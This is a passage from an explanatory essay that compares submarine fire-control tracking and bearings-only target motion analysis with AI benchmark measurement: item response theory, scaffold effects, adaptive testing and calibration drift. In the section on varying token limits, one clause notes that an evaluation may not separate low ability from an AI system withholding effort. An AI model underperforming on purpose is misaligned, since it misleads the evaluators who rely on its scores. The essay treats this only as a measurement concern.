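Gagnon and Callanon also tried fitting a curve instead of a straight line. With the same long-range target and the same four minutes of history, the curve gave a probability of only 0.65 after two minutes. Its predictions were less certain, so a given difference between prediction and observation was weaker evidence. If the system missed a turn at first, the curve also tended to bend to follow it, which made later differences smaller. A more flexible model can therefore be worse at detecting a change, even if it fits past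 data better.

A large residual can have several causes. The target may have turned, the look may have been bad, or the crew may have underestimated their errors all along. Small residuals can also mislead. The wrong mast height in the earlier example makes every range a quarter too long. To the crew of a nearly stationary submarine, the ship then seems to follow a straight track at a steady speed that is a quarter too high. The predictions match the observations, so the residuals stay small despite the error.

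### Allowing for turns in advance

Another approach is to keep the gain from falling so far by setting Q above zero. The filter then adds some uncertainty at every prediction, and old looks gradually lose their influence. Welch and Bishop note that when Q and R are constant, the gain soon settles at a fixed value, which engineers can calculate in advance. A fixed gain can therefore be the right choice if the looks are regular and equally good, but submarine crews rarely had looks that were either.

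Suppose the filter in the example allows the ship's velocity to shift at random by about 1 knot on each axis every three minutes. The position gain then settles at 0.64, and the filter makes 30% of the full velocity correction. Two observations after the 60-degree turn, its position estimate is 400 yards off to the side instead of 1,200, and its estimate of the sideways speed is 6.4 knots instead of 1.1. But its estimates are noisier when the ship is steady, with a typical velocity error of 1.5 knots, compared with 0.2 for the other filter.

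Nicklas (1989) found the same trade-off with real tracks in *An Application of a Kalman Filter Fixed Interval Smoothing Algorithm*, a thesis on data from the Navy's torpedo ranges at Keyport, Washington. With a small Q, his filter produced a smooth track but drifted to one side after the target seemed to turn sharply. When he made Q 100 times larger, the track was much noisier but no longer drifted. The calculated variance of the position along one axis settled at about 11 square feet with the larger Q, compared with 5 with the smaller one. Given his assumed observation variance of 25 square feet, the position gains work out to roughly 0.4 and 0.2. He had no separate record of the target's true position, so he judged the tracks against the raw data.

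Olmstead and Goheen (1979), in *A Multiunit Relative Localization and Tracking Algorithm for OTH Targeting*, tried to avoid choosing one value of Q for all conditions. Their filter, MURLOC, was meant for ships that shared observations of a target over the horizon. It recalculated Q from each new residual. It divided the residual by its expected size to get d, then computed the factor 1 − exp(−d²/2), which is 0.39 for a residual of the expected size and 0.86 for one twice as large. It multiplied the squared residual by this factor and added the result to the variance of the predicted position, with matching increases for velocity.

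This rule responds very quickly on the sideways axis of the 60-degree turn. The first residual after the turn is 4.3 times its expected size, so the position gain jumps from 0.32 to 0.96 and the estimated sideways speed goes straight to 9.9 knots. But the rule does not distinguish a turn from a bad reading. A residual of twice the expected size, which chance alone would produce on about one look in 20, would still raise the gain to 0.85. Olmstead and Goheen accepted this sensitivity so that the filter could follow a turning ship.

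MURLOC was tested on 50 simulated runs in which two ships tracked a third, with a set of observations every 10 minutes. The target moved at 24 knots and turned by 90 degrees after 40 minutes. MURLOC's average position error was close to that of a comparison method, even though that method had been given the time of the turn. Its velocity errors were much worse, at about 10 knots even at best. Adapting the gain helped the filter follow the turn, but MURLOC still underestimated its errors. It calculated a circle that should have contained the target's true position in half of the runs, but the circle did so less often.

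### What the operator and the filter each contributed

The TDC's operator could use information that appears nowhere in the filter's equations. The captain could tell him that the ship was showing a different side or that the last look had been hurried. He knew that his targets zigzagged, and he could check the speed against the bow wave and the propeller count. A filter can use all of these, but someone first has to write an observation model for each one and quantify its errors. A filter can also give less weight to a hurried look if someone supplies a larger variance for it.

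Knowing when a ship has turned is especially valuable. In the MURLOC simulations, the comparison method that was given the time of the turn produced much smaller velocity errors than the methods that used only the observations. An officer who sees the turn through the periscope supplies the same information, possibly long before the residuals provide convincing evidence of a turn.

The filter keeps track of how the errors in position and velocity are linked, which would be very hard to do by eye. It applies the same rule to every observation, so a crew's fatigue or attachment to an early guess doesn't change the gain. It also gives a figure for its uncertainty. Wartime crews accounted for theirs more roughly, by firing a wider spread of torpedoes when they thought their estimates were poor.

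There is little direct evidence on whether manual plotting or the computer did better. Gagnon and Callanon calculated that the typical error in range would be about 8.2 times as large with a manual plot as with their computer. But they assumed that the person plotting fitted the data perfectly, took one bearing a minute instead of one every two seconds, and had a typical bearing error of 0.3 degrees instead of 0.2. Taking thirty times as many bearings reduces the error by a factor of √30, or about 5.5, and the more accurate bearings reduce it by another factor of 1.5, which together make 8.2. The computer's whole calculated advantage therefore comes from handling data faster and more precisely, and the comparison leaves out human judgement, good or bad. They also thought that looking at a plot of the bearings might be good enough to spot a turn at short range. Their next step was to connect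 a console to a computer and find out which quantities the operator should control.

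## When matching the observations does not fix the state

A TDC's predictions could match what the crew observed while its settings were wrong, as in the earlier example of the wrong mast height. This can happen even when every observation is perfect and the motion and observation models are correct, because two different states may predict exactly the same observations.

A state is observable if the available observations would determine it uniquely if they were free of error. Observability matters most for a submarine that stays deep and listens. A listening sonar gives the direction of a sound but not its distance, so the crew must work out the target's range, course and speed from bearings alone. According to the Naval Submarine League, Lieutenant Frank Lynch devised a method for such sound-only approaches early in the Second World War and used it throughout the war.

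### Two ships with the same bearings

Suppose a stationary submarine hears a ship due north. The ship is 2,000 yards away and moving east at 10 knots. After three minutes it has moved 1,000 yards east, so it bears about 27 degrees, and after six minutes it bears 45 degrees.

Now suppose the ship is 4,000 yards away and moving east at 20 knots. The distance and speed are both doubled, so the bearings are always the same. A ship three times as far away at three times the speed would match them too. The crew could set the TDC for the wrong ship, take a thousand perfect bearings, find that every residual was zero, and still probably miss. With a 46-knot torpedo and the ship due north, they should aim about 13 degrees ahead of the nearer ship but about 26 degrees ahead of the farther one.

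*Bearings-Only Target Motion Analysis* (2015), a chapter from the textbook *Naval Operations Analysis*, explains why extra bearings don't help. If both vessels hold their course and speed, three different bearings are enough to calculate all the others, so a fourth tells the crew nothing new. The three bearings do reveal the direction in which the target is moving relative to the submarine. For equally spaced bearings, the angle between that direction and the first bearing has a cotangent of

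2 cot(total change in bearing) − cot(change over the first interval)

In the example this is 2 cot 45° − cot 26.6°, or 2 − 2 = 0, so the angle is 90 degrees and the target is moving due east. Its range and speed remain unknown.

### Why the submarine has to manoeuvre

If the submarine could jump 500 yards east at the three-minute mark, the nearer ship would bear about 14 degrees and the farther one about 21 degrees, so a single bearing would show which was real. But a submarine making 5 knots needs three minutes to cover 500 yards, so it would not arrive until the six-minute mark, when the two bearings would differ by less.

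| Minutes since the start | Either ship, seen from the original position | Nearer ship, seen from 500 yards east | Farther ship, seen from 500 yards east |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27° | 14° | 21° |
| 6 | 45° | 37° | 41° |
| 9 | 56° | 51° | 54° |

Bearings from one place give the shape of the target's track but not its size, so tracks of different sizes fit equally well. Moving a known distance, here 500 yards, lets the crew tell them apart because the move changes the bearing of a near ship more than that of a distant one.

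The textbook proves that no number of bearings can determine the range while the submarine keeps a straight course and constant speed. If the submarine had been running north at 5 knots from the start, for example, the nearer ship would give the same bearings as a ship 4,000 yards away making 20.6 knots on a course of 104 degrees, so even the target's course would be uncertain.

The oceanographer and former submarine officer Fred Spiess found the first complete method for using bearings alone. In *Complete Solution Of The Bearings Only Approach Problem*, Spiess (1953) explains that crews had previously either taken about six bearings during a specialised series of manoeuvres or taken three and assumed a range or speed. He showed that four bearings are generally enough.

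His simplest method uses rulers marked with the distance a ship covers at a given speed. In the example, a 10-knot ruler laid across the first three bearings fits at 2,000 yards, and a 20-knot ruler fits at 4,000. The crew extend both to the time of the fourth bearing, mark the two positions and draw a line through them. The target must be somewhere on that line, so a fourth bearing that crosses it gives the target's position. But if the submarine hasn't moved, the fourth bearing runs along the line, and every point on it remains possible.

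John Ekelund, an instructor at the US Submarine School, devised a quicker method in 1958. It compares the bearing rate just before and just after the submarine changes its motion:

range = change in the submarine's speed across the line of sight ÷ fall in the bearing rate

While the submarine is stationary and the ship is due north, both possible ships have a bearing rate of 9.5 degrees a minute. If the submarine could instantly start moving east at 5 knots, the rate would fall to 4.8 for the nearer ship and 7.2 for the farther one. Five knots is 167 yards a minute, and dividing this by the fall in the rate, in radians a minute, gives a range of 2,000 yards for the nearer ship and 4,000 for the farther one.

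An observable state can still be hard to measure. If the crew read the second rate half a degree a minute too high, they would put the nearer ship about 230 yards too far away and the farther one about 1,060 yards too far. The rate falls less for the farther ship, so the same error has a larger effect on the estimated distance.

### Manoeuvres that do not help

Even after the observer changes course or speed, more than one target track may fit the bearings. Nardone and Aidala (1981), in *Observability Criteria for Bearings-Only Target Motion Analysis*, give exact conditions for a manoeuvre to single out one track. They derive these conditions in an earlier memorandum, *Necessary and Sufficient Observability Conditions for Bearings-Only Target Motion Analysis* (1980). They assume perfect bearings and a target on a steady course, so any remaining uncertainty comes from the geometry.

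Their condition compares the submarine's actual position with where it would have been without the manoeuvre. If the difference always lies along the current line to the target, the bearings are the same as if the submarine had held its course, and the range remains unknown. Any other manoeuvre gives a unique answer.

In the two-ship example, the submarine could move slowly forward along a curve that kept it on the straight line between its starting point and the target. At three minutes it would be somewhere on the 27-degree line, and at six minutes somewhere on the 45-degree line. Both possible ships would be on the same line each time, so their bearings would still agree. This contradicted a common belief that any manoeuvre would be enough to fix the target's state as long as the bearing was changing.

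Nardone and Aidala thought their result might have little effect on tactics, because submarines normally travel in straight legs with turns between them, which almost always satisfies the condition. They advised more care when the target is far away, because its bearing hardly changes, or when the crew get only occasional bearings. In the textbook's example of the second problem, two bearings before a turn and two after it fit two different targets.

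### Using a guess in place of a manoeuvre

The crew can also use other information to decide between the possible ranges. If the sound operator's propeller count puts the ship's speed at 10 knots, only the range of 2,000 yards fits. If the sonar cannot detect a ship beyond 3,000 yards that day, the crew can rule out the farther range.

The Naval Submarine League's *The Short-Range Encounter Problem* describes a method of this sort for close encounters between submarines. According to the paper, guessing the target's speed to within 2 knots gives its course to within about 10 degrees and its range to within 15%. The accuracy must depend on the situation, though, because for the stationary submarine in the example, guessing 12 knots instead of 10 gives a range of 2,400 yards, which is 20% too far.

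If the crew guesses the target's speed wrong, they can't detect the mistake from the bearings, which fit 12 knots and 2,400 yards as well as they fit the true speed and range. A Kalman filter has the same problem, because its range estimate would depend on the speed the crew assumed at the start. A manoeuvre takes longer and may move the submarine out of position, but it provides new evidence, so the crew doesn't have to assume a speed.

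### The zero and unit of an ability scale

AI test scores similarly do not determine a unique set of abilities and difficulties. Item response theory uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves its predictions unchanged. Doubling them all and halving the scale parameter also leaves the predictions unchanged, much as doubling both range and speed did not change the ship's bearings.

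Collecting more scores cannot show which version is right. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) makes the general point that something outside the data has to fix the scale's zero point and unit. Evaluators usually fix them by choosing certain questions or models as anchors.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It sets the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope, which governs how fast scores rise with ability, to 1. The research organisation Epoch AI now uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, but anchors the scale to two models. Its *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models therefore have no margin of error, and every other model's margin describes its position relative to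 these two. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) instead uses a fixed set of questions for each category, to which it can later attach new ones.

The choice of anchors is much less harmful than the ambiguity about the ship. A crew who get the ship's true range wrong will miss, but ability has no true zero to get wrong, and changing the anchors doesn't alter which model is ahead or whether one gap is twice another. However, because the anchors are a choice, a reader can't tell from a score of 150 alone what a system can do. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls absolute values on its index meaningless by themselves. It gives the unit some practical meaning by comparing it with an outside measure, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of that length.

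A more serious problem arises when groups of results do not overlap. Suppose one laboratory's models take only test A, another's take only test B, and the tests share no questions. The first group may score higher because its models are better or because its test is easier. Each group has its own arbitrary zero, so more results of the same kind will not put them on a common scale. Giving one model both tests would begin to link the two scales, if its ability is the same on each. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, partly to ensure enough overlap.

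### One ability or many

Even with a fixed scale, a single score can combine several abilities. A system that gets 70 questions right on a test of 50 physics and 50 history questions may have scored 45 in physics and 25 in history, or the reverse. Repeating the test and recording only the total will never show which.

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) examines a real case. MMLU is a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and about 78% of the questions are outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Across 1,000 models with publicly available weights, ability in the scientific and technical subjects correlated at 0.965 with ability in the rest. Despite this high correlation, someone who picked the top 50 models by total score for technical work would miss about 22% of the models that belonged in the technical top 50.

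Researchers often look for separate abilities with factor analysis, which estimates how few underlying quantities, or factors, could explain why scores rise and fall together. The results vary. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70%, but that up to three factors were larger than chance would produce. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) calculated that the main factor's share of the variation on four benchmarks fell from 92% to 64% after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The later figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence of a change.

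Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied two tests to the same data, a 6 July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard with 12 benchmarks and 421 model configurations (a configuration is a model with a particular reasoning or effort setting). Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning they imitate paid professional work or tasks with several steps and tools. The main tests used only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Zhu set the hypotheses and pass marks before the analysis.

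The structural analysis tested whether the economic benchmarks formed a factor of their own. It compared the variation each factor captured with the variation expected from random data of the same size, on a scale where the total for 12 benchmarks is 12. The first factor captured 9.53, far above the random threshold of 1.79, but the second captured 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. By this test, there was one general capability and no separate economic one, and adjusting the scores for the models' release dates didn't change that result.

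The predictive test hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of those 11 explained 77.1% of the variation and a three-factor summary explained 80.8%, so by this test a single number leaves out some useful information. On scores scaled to a variance of 1, the three-factor summary reduced the average squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. The improvement was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks.

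The two tests disagree largely because they have different standards. The structural test requires a second factor to stand out from the patterns that chance creates in a table of only 96 rows, while the predictive test only requires the extra detail to reduce the error reliably, even if slightly. A real but minor second ability could easily fail the structural test and pass the predictive one.

The predictive result holds for linear methods, which fitted best, but reverses for methods based on decision trees. Three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better on average, so the missing information is not specifically economic. The predictors for each economic benchmark always included the other three, and Zhu notes that hiding all four at once would be a sharper test.

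The choice of models may matter as much as the choice of test. The main factor in Zhu's data was closely associated with release date, because newer models tend to be better at most things. If every model improved at physics and history together, we could not tell from their scores whether these were one ability or two. Specialised models are more informative. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall ability predicted. On a benchmark with images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the laboratories optimise for different skills.

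Evidence of several abilities doesn't identify them. The same scores fit the pair "physics" and "history" as well as the pair "general knowledge" and "being better at physics than history". *SkillEval* (2026) found that when researchers repeatedly fitted a model with several unnamed abilities, the resulting profiles had a correlation of about zero, and only 0.10 to 0.43 after they rotated the profiles to match. Tying each ability to a named skill in advance raised the correlation to 0.96. That makes the profiles repeatable, but the list of skills is an assumption that could be wrong, like the guess at a ship's speed.

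### What an evaluator can vary

An evaluator can do something like a manoeuvre by changing the test so that rival explanations predict different results. Suppose a system fails a set of physics problems written in Finnish. It may be weak at physics or weak at Finnish. Another hundred such problems will not show which, but giving it the same problems in English probably will.

Testing a model with different scaffolds can separate its ability from the scaffold's effect. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with its maker's own. Neither score alone shows how much the scaffold contributed.

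*Model or Scaffold?* shows how much this can distort a whole leaderboard. On SWE-bench Verified, another coding benchmark, 93 of 111 models appeared with only one scaffold. The analysis attributed 53% of the variation in ability to the model and 38% to the scaffold when it used all the runs, but 81% to the model and 14% to the scaffold when it used only the part of the data where different models shared scaffolds. More runs of those 93 models with their usual scaffolds would not have corrected the first estimate, just as more bearings from a stationary submarine would not have given the range.

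The scaffold does not always matter this much. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that it explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether attempts succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. If about half the attempts succeed, 0.3% means a typical scaffold moves the success rate by roughly 3 percentage points. The scaffold had a larger effect on cost, and one model used twice as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per solved task with one scaffold as with another. But the evaluators had to try several scaffolds to find out how much the scaffold mattered.

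Evaluators can also vary the time or computation a system is allowed. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that systems solved around 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. Under a lower limit, a system that needed more tokens would have looked the same as one that lacked the skill. Raising the limit can distinguish the two, though it may not distinguish low ability from withheld effort.

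Some changes are as uninformative as moving along the bearing line. If an evaluator makes the physics problems harder and the Finnish more obscure at the same time, both explanations predict a lower score. If each model gets a new scaffold but no two models share one, the evaluator still can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the scaffold. Changing one thing at a time is better, as is trying enough combinations to separate the effects.

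Which effects need to be separated depends on the decision. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out that a model's fit with a particular scaffold is useful information when choosing a complete system, but a source of error when ranking the models alone. Testing more tasks with the same scaffold may therefore be enough for choosing a system, but ranking models requires testing with more scaffolds.

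The comparison with a manoeuvre is imperfect because a submarine's turn doesn't change the target's speed, whereas a new tool can change an AI system's abilities. To separate the model from the scaffold, an evaluator has to assume that something carries over between setups. *Model or Scaffold?* assumes that each contributes a fixed amount to ability and adds a term for pairs that work unusually well or badly together. That term accounted for only 5% of the variation where models shared scaffolds, so the assumption seems reasonable there, but a model that works with only one scaffold would violate it.

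## Estimating an unchanging AI model's ability from test questions

Prediction and correction carry over best to AI testing when an evaluator keeps the model, prompt and scaffold fixed, treats the ability of interest as a single number, and has questions of known difficulty. The motion model is then that ability stays constant, so the estimate does not become less certain between questions, as the estimate of a ship's position does while the periscope is down.

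The simplest item response model, the one-parameter model, serves as the observation model:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability is 3 units below a question's difficulty has a 5% chance of passing, and one whose ability is 3 units above it has a 95% chance.

### The adaptive testing loop

An adaptive test starts with a rough estimate, such as an ability of 0 (the average for known models) with a variance of 1. It then repeats these steps:

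1. Choose the question that should be most informative at the current estimate.
2. Predict the chance of success, p.
3. Ask the question and subtract p from the result (1 or 0) to get the residual.
4. Correct the estimate and its variance.
5. Stop if the standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is small enough.

A common approximation to Bayes' rule gives the corrections:

new variance = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ old variance + p(1 − p))

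new estimate = old estimate + new variance × (result − p)

Suppose the first question has difficulty 0 and the model passes it. The prediction was 0.5, so the residual is 0.5. The new variance is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8, and the estimate rises by 0.8 × 0.5 to 0.4. The table continues the example, with each question's difficulty matched to the latest estimate.

| Question | Difficulty | Result | Residual | New estimate | New standard error |
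|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Pass | +0.5 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.40 | Pass | +0.5 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.73 | Fail | −0.5 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.45 | Fail | −0.5 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The new variance sets how far each residual moves the estimate, as the gain does in a Kalman filter. The residuals here are all the same size, but each one moves the estimate less than the last because the estimate has become more certain. At this rate, the test needs 41 questions to reach a standard error of 0.3 and 396 to reach 0.1.

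The loop can also understate its error, as the filter can. If an AI model fails easy questions and passes hard ones, the one-parameter model is probably wrong for it, but the calculated error keeps shrinking.

### Why the choice of question matters

The term p(1 − p) in the first equation is the question's Fisher information, which measures how much one answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about ability. It is highest, at 0.25, when the model has an even chance of passing.

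If a model's true ability is 0, then 100 questions of difficulty 0 provide 25 units of information. If we ignore the starting estimate, the standard error is 1 ÷ √25, or 0.20. A question of difficulty 3 provides only about 0.045 units, because the model will almost certainly fail it and the evaluator learns little from a failure they expected. With 100 of those questions, the standard error is about 0.47, and the evaluator would need about 553 of them to reach 0.20.

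Questions can also differ in discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The two-parameter model multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty by a discrimination value, a, and the information becomes a²p(1 − p). A well-matched question with a discrimination of 2 gives as much information as four with a discrimination of 1. A three-parameter model adds the chance of passing by luck. Blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time on a question with four options, which cuts the information from a well-matched question from 0.25 to 0.15.

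### A proof that the method is efficient

Test designers had long chosen questions by Fisher information as a rule of thumb. Kim, Ahn and Min (2025), in *On the Optimality of Tracking Fisher Information in Adaptive Testing*, proved that in the long run no method can do substantially better, under these conditions:

- Ability is a single fixed number.
- The chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, through a known formula that rises smoothly.
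- Once the questions are chosen, the answers are independent of one another.
- Questions are available at every difficulty within a range that includes the ideal one.

Their method estimates ability as the value at which the expected number of passes equals the actual number. It then selects the question with the most information at that estimate. When the number of questions t is large, each new answer moves the estimate by about 4/t times the residual, which agrees with the equations above.

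The first part of the theorem covers tests with a fixed number of questions, T. As T grows, the chance that the final estimate is wrong by more than a margin ε shrinks roughly like exp(−T × I × ε² ÷ 2), where I is the most information one question can provide. No method whose estimate eventually converges to the true ability can make this chance shrink faster, apart from terms that become negligible when ε is small.

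The second part concerns a test that continues until the chance of such an error is at most δ. The average number of questions grows like 2 ln(1/δ) ÷ (I × ε²) as δ becomes very small, and again no method can make it grow more slowly. For a margin of 0.2 and the one-parameter model, making an error ten times less likely takes about 461 more questions by this formula, and took about 489 more in Kim and colleagues' simulations.

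In the simulations, the adaptive test needed 792 questions on average to get within 0.2 of the true ability with at most a 5% chance of failure. A test of random questions with difficulties within one unit of the true ability needed 849, only 7% more, and a test of questions all one unit too hard needed 1,003. Adaptive choice would save more questions if difficulties varied more widely. If they were spread evenly from 3 units below the model's ability to 3 units above, a random question would provide about 0.15 units of information on average, so a random test would need about two-thirds more questions than an ideal one.

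Real benchmarks only partly meet the theorem's conditions. They have a limited number of questions, which often differ in discrimination and in how easy they are to guess. Even the hardest question may be too easy for a very strong model, so no question is well matched to its ability.

### Experiments with language models

Before an adaptive test can begin, evaluators must estimate how hard each question is, using results from models that have already answered it. This step is called calibration. Balkır and colleagues use a simple formula that sets the average model's ability to 0 and makes a question's difficulty the natural logarithm of its failure rate divided by its success rate. If 20% of models pass a question, its difficulty is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.4.

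The largest of these experiments used more than 3,000 models from a public leaderboard. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, calibrated five benchmarks with 90% of the models and tested the method on the rest. Each test had between 30 and 500 questions and stopped once the calculated standard error was low enough. The table gives the results for three benchmarks with the strictest limit, a standard error of 0.1. The errors in the table are average differences from the result on the whole benchmark.

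| Benchmark | Questions asked, on average | Error in ability | Error in ability with 100 random questions | Error in percentage score | Error in percentage score with 100 random questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |

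For predicting the percentage score, adaptive testing saved between 30% and 59% of the questions compared with asking 100 random ones, which did about as well. This comparison is fairer than one with the full benchmark. Adaptive testing asked only 41 questions out of HellaSwag's 5,600, but most of that saving comes from the benchmark having far more questions than a rough estimate needs.

The results also suggest that the calculated standard errors were too small. If the standard error were 0.1 and the errors were normal, the average absolute error in ability would be about 0.08. On WinoGrande and HellaSwag it was about twice that. A few tests may have hit the 500-question limit before reaching the target standard error, but the average test was too short for this to have happened often.

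Balkır and colleagues wanted to rank models rather than measure each one precisely, so their test stops once it can separate neighbours in the ranking with enough confidence. They ran 21 models on five tasks with graded scores, such as summarising and translating. In each round they calibrated the questions with 17 models and ranked the other four. Using 2% of the questions, the method ordered about seven in eight pairs of models correctly, compared with about four in five when the same number of questions was chosen at random. The 2% excludes calibration. With calibration included, the method saves work only after about 70 model evaluations on the same dataset.

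Adaptive selection is not always better than choosing questions at random. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied adaptive selection to six benchmarks that test whether models respond safely. They repeatedly held out 10 models, calibrated the questions using the other models, and checked whether a short test ranked the 10 in the same order as the full benchmark. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is the same.

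| Benchmark | Total questions | Questions asked | Rank correlation, adaptive | Rank correlation, best random method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

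On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 questions, while the adaptive test was still below that after 3,000. This may be because only 19 models were available to calibrate more than 11,000 questions. But WMDP had equally few models, and the adaptive test slightly outperformed random selection there.

### When the difficulties come from older models

Calibration drift is probably the most serious practical problem with these methods. Developers mostly want to test new models, but the estimates of each question's difficulty come from older models' results. A question that was hard for last year's models may be easy for this year's for reasons unrelated to general ability.

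Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, measured the effect on fixed short tests. They predicted scores on seven benchmarks from a tenth of the questions, after calibrating with 30 models. Their own method selects questions that are informative about the total score but not redundant with one another, then predicts the total by regression. In the harder trial, the calibrating models came from the weaker half of the leaderboard and the tested models from the top 30%.

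| Method | Typical error, similar models | Typical error, much stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Selected questions with regression | 1.9 points | 11.4 points |
| A method based on item response theory | 2.4 points | 4.3 points |
| Average of random questions | 3.5 points | 3.8 points |
| Random questions with a correction | 3.0 points | 3.6 points |

The method that was best for familiar models did very badly on stronger ones. Item response theory did much better on the stronger models, but still worse than a plain random sample. The corrected method also starts with a random sample, then uses the older models' results to adjust for whether that sample was unusually easy or hard. Because it uses those results only for the adjustment, it is less affected when they poorly predict a new model's performance.

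A new model family caused much less error than a jump in ability. The error of Bowyer and colleagues' regression method hardly changed when they tested families left out of the calibration. Li and colleagues found something similar with adaptive tests on the science benchmark ARC. Leaving all 321 models of the Mixtral family out of the calibration raised the average error in ability from 0.084 to 0.091. Calibrating with models released before May 2024 and testing later ones raised it to 0.126, which is still small enough for many purposes.

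One remedy is to recalibrate regularly. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, recommends checking short tests on newly released models and refreshing them when they stop working well. It concludes that no single fraction of questions can be safely removed from every benchmark.

Recalibration also needs enough models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found in simulations that the uncertainty in the questions' parameters falls with the square root of the number of calibrating models, so halving it takes four times as many models. Many models on public leaderboards are closely related. Paquin and Jain found that their 1,000 models covered only 50 combinations of family and size. They consider this harmless for estimating difficulty, but if related models tend to make the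 same mistakes, the true uncertainty could be larger than it seems. In the extreme case, where the 1,000 models provide only as much information as 50 independent ones, it would be about 4.5 times as large.

The residuals can show that a few questions have become easier, because a new model will pass those questions more often than expected from its other answers. The evaluator can then remove them. But if every question has become easier by the same amount, perhaps because the whole benchmark leaked into the training data, the results will look exactly like those of a more able model unless the evaluator adds new questions that could not have leaked.

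### When answers are not independent

The standard error calculation assumes that each answer is separate evidence about ability. Five questions about the same passage violate this assumption, because a model that misreads the passage may fail them all.

Suppose a test has 100 questions in groups of five, and the unexplained parts of any two answers in a group have a correlation of 0.2. The test provides about as much information as 56 independent questions, and the true standard error is about 0.27 instead of 0.20. An evaluator can avoid the problem by using one question from each group, or account for it by adding a group term to the statistical model. Li and colleagues found that their item response model had a good or acceptable fit on all five benchmarks, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the answers were fully independent.

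Adaptive tests create another kind of dependence, because earlier answers determine which questions come next. This is much less of a problem. Kim and colleagues account for it in their proof by showing that the early estimates are good enough to lead to well-chosen questions later.

### Prompts, sampling and missing answers

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, because most systems choose their words partly at random. The item response model already allows for this randomness. An evaluator can reduce its effect by repeating questions, but ten attempts at one question give less information about general ability than one attempt at each of ten questions.

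Repeating questions does not correct for a poor prompt. If the prompt lowers measured ability by 0.5, a test that stops at a standard error of 0.1 will underestimate ability by five standard errors. Ling and colleagues say that a short test should use the same prompts, sampling settings and scaffold as the full one, and that evaluators should separately study the effect of changing them.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a wrong answer. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that uses estimated ability as its main score, treats empty or cut-off responses as missing if they result from technical faults. GPT-5.4 failed in this way on 2.3% of attempts at its highest effort setting, which lowered its average score below that of the next-highest setting. Leaving out those attempts reversed the order. Excluding them seems right for measuring what the model can do, but a customer who needs an answer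 every time would want to count them.

### From a precise score to a capability

Even a perfectly calibrated test may measure the wrong thing. The evaluator calculates the number that best explains the pattern of passes and fails, then decides to call it "reasoning" or "safety".

Two models with the same score can have different estimated abilities. Li and colleagues describe two that each scored 83.3% on WinoGrande but had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6 because the first did better on the harder questions. *Position* (2025) points out that item response theory defines ability differently from average accuracy, so evaluators should say which definition they are using. Someone who wants to know how many WinoGrande questions a model will get right should treat these two models as equal.

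Li and colleagues reply that the estimated abilities are more than another way of adding up the answers. When they split WinoGrande randomly in half, the two halves' rankings of models correlated at 0.981 using estimated ability and 0.943 using accuracy. Across two different mathematics benchmarks, the correlations were 0.738 using ability and 0.504 using accuracy. The mathematics result is stronger evidence, because a quirk of one benchmark's format could make its two halves agree but would be less likely to carry over to another benchmark.

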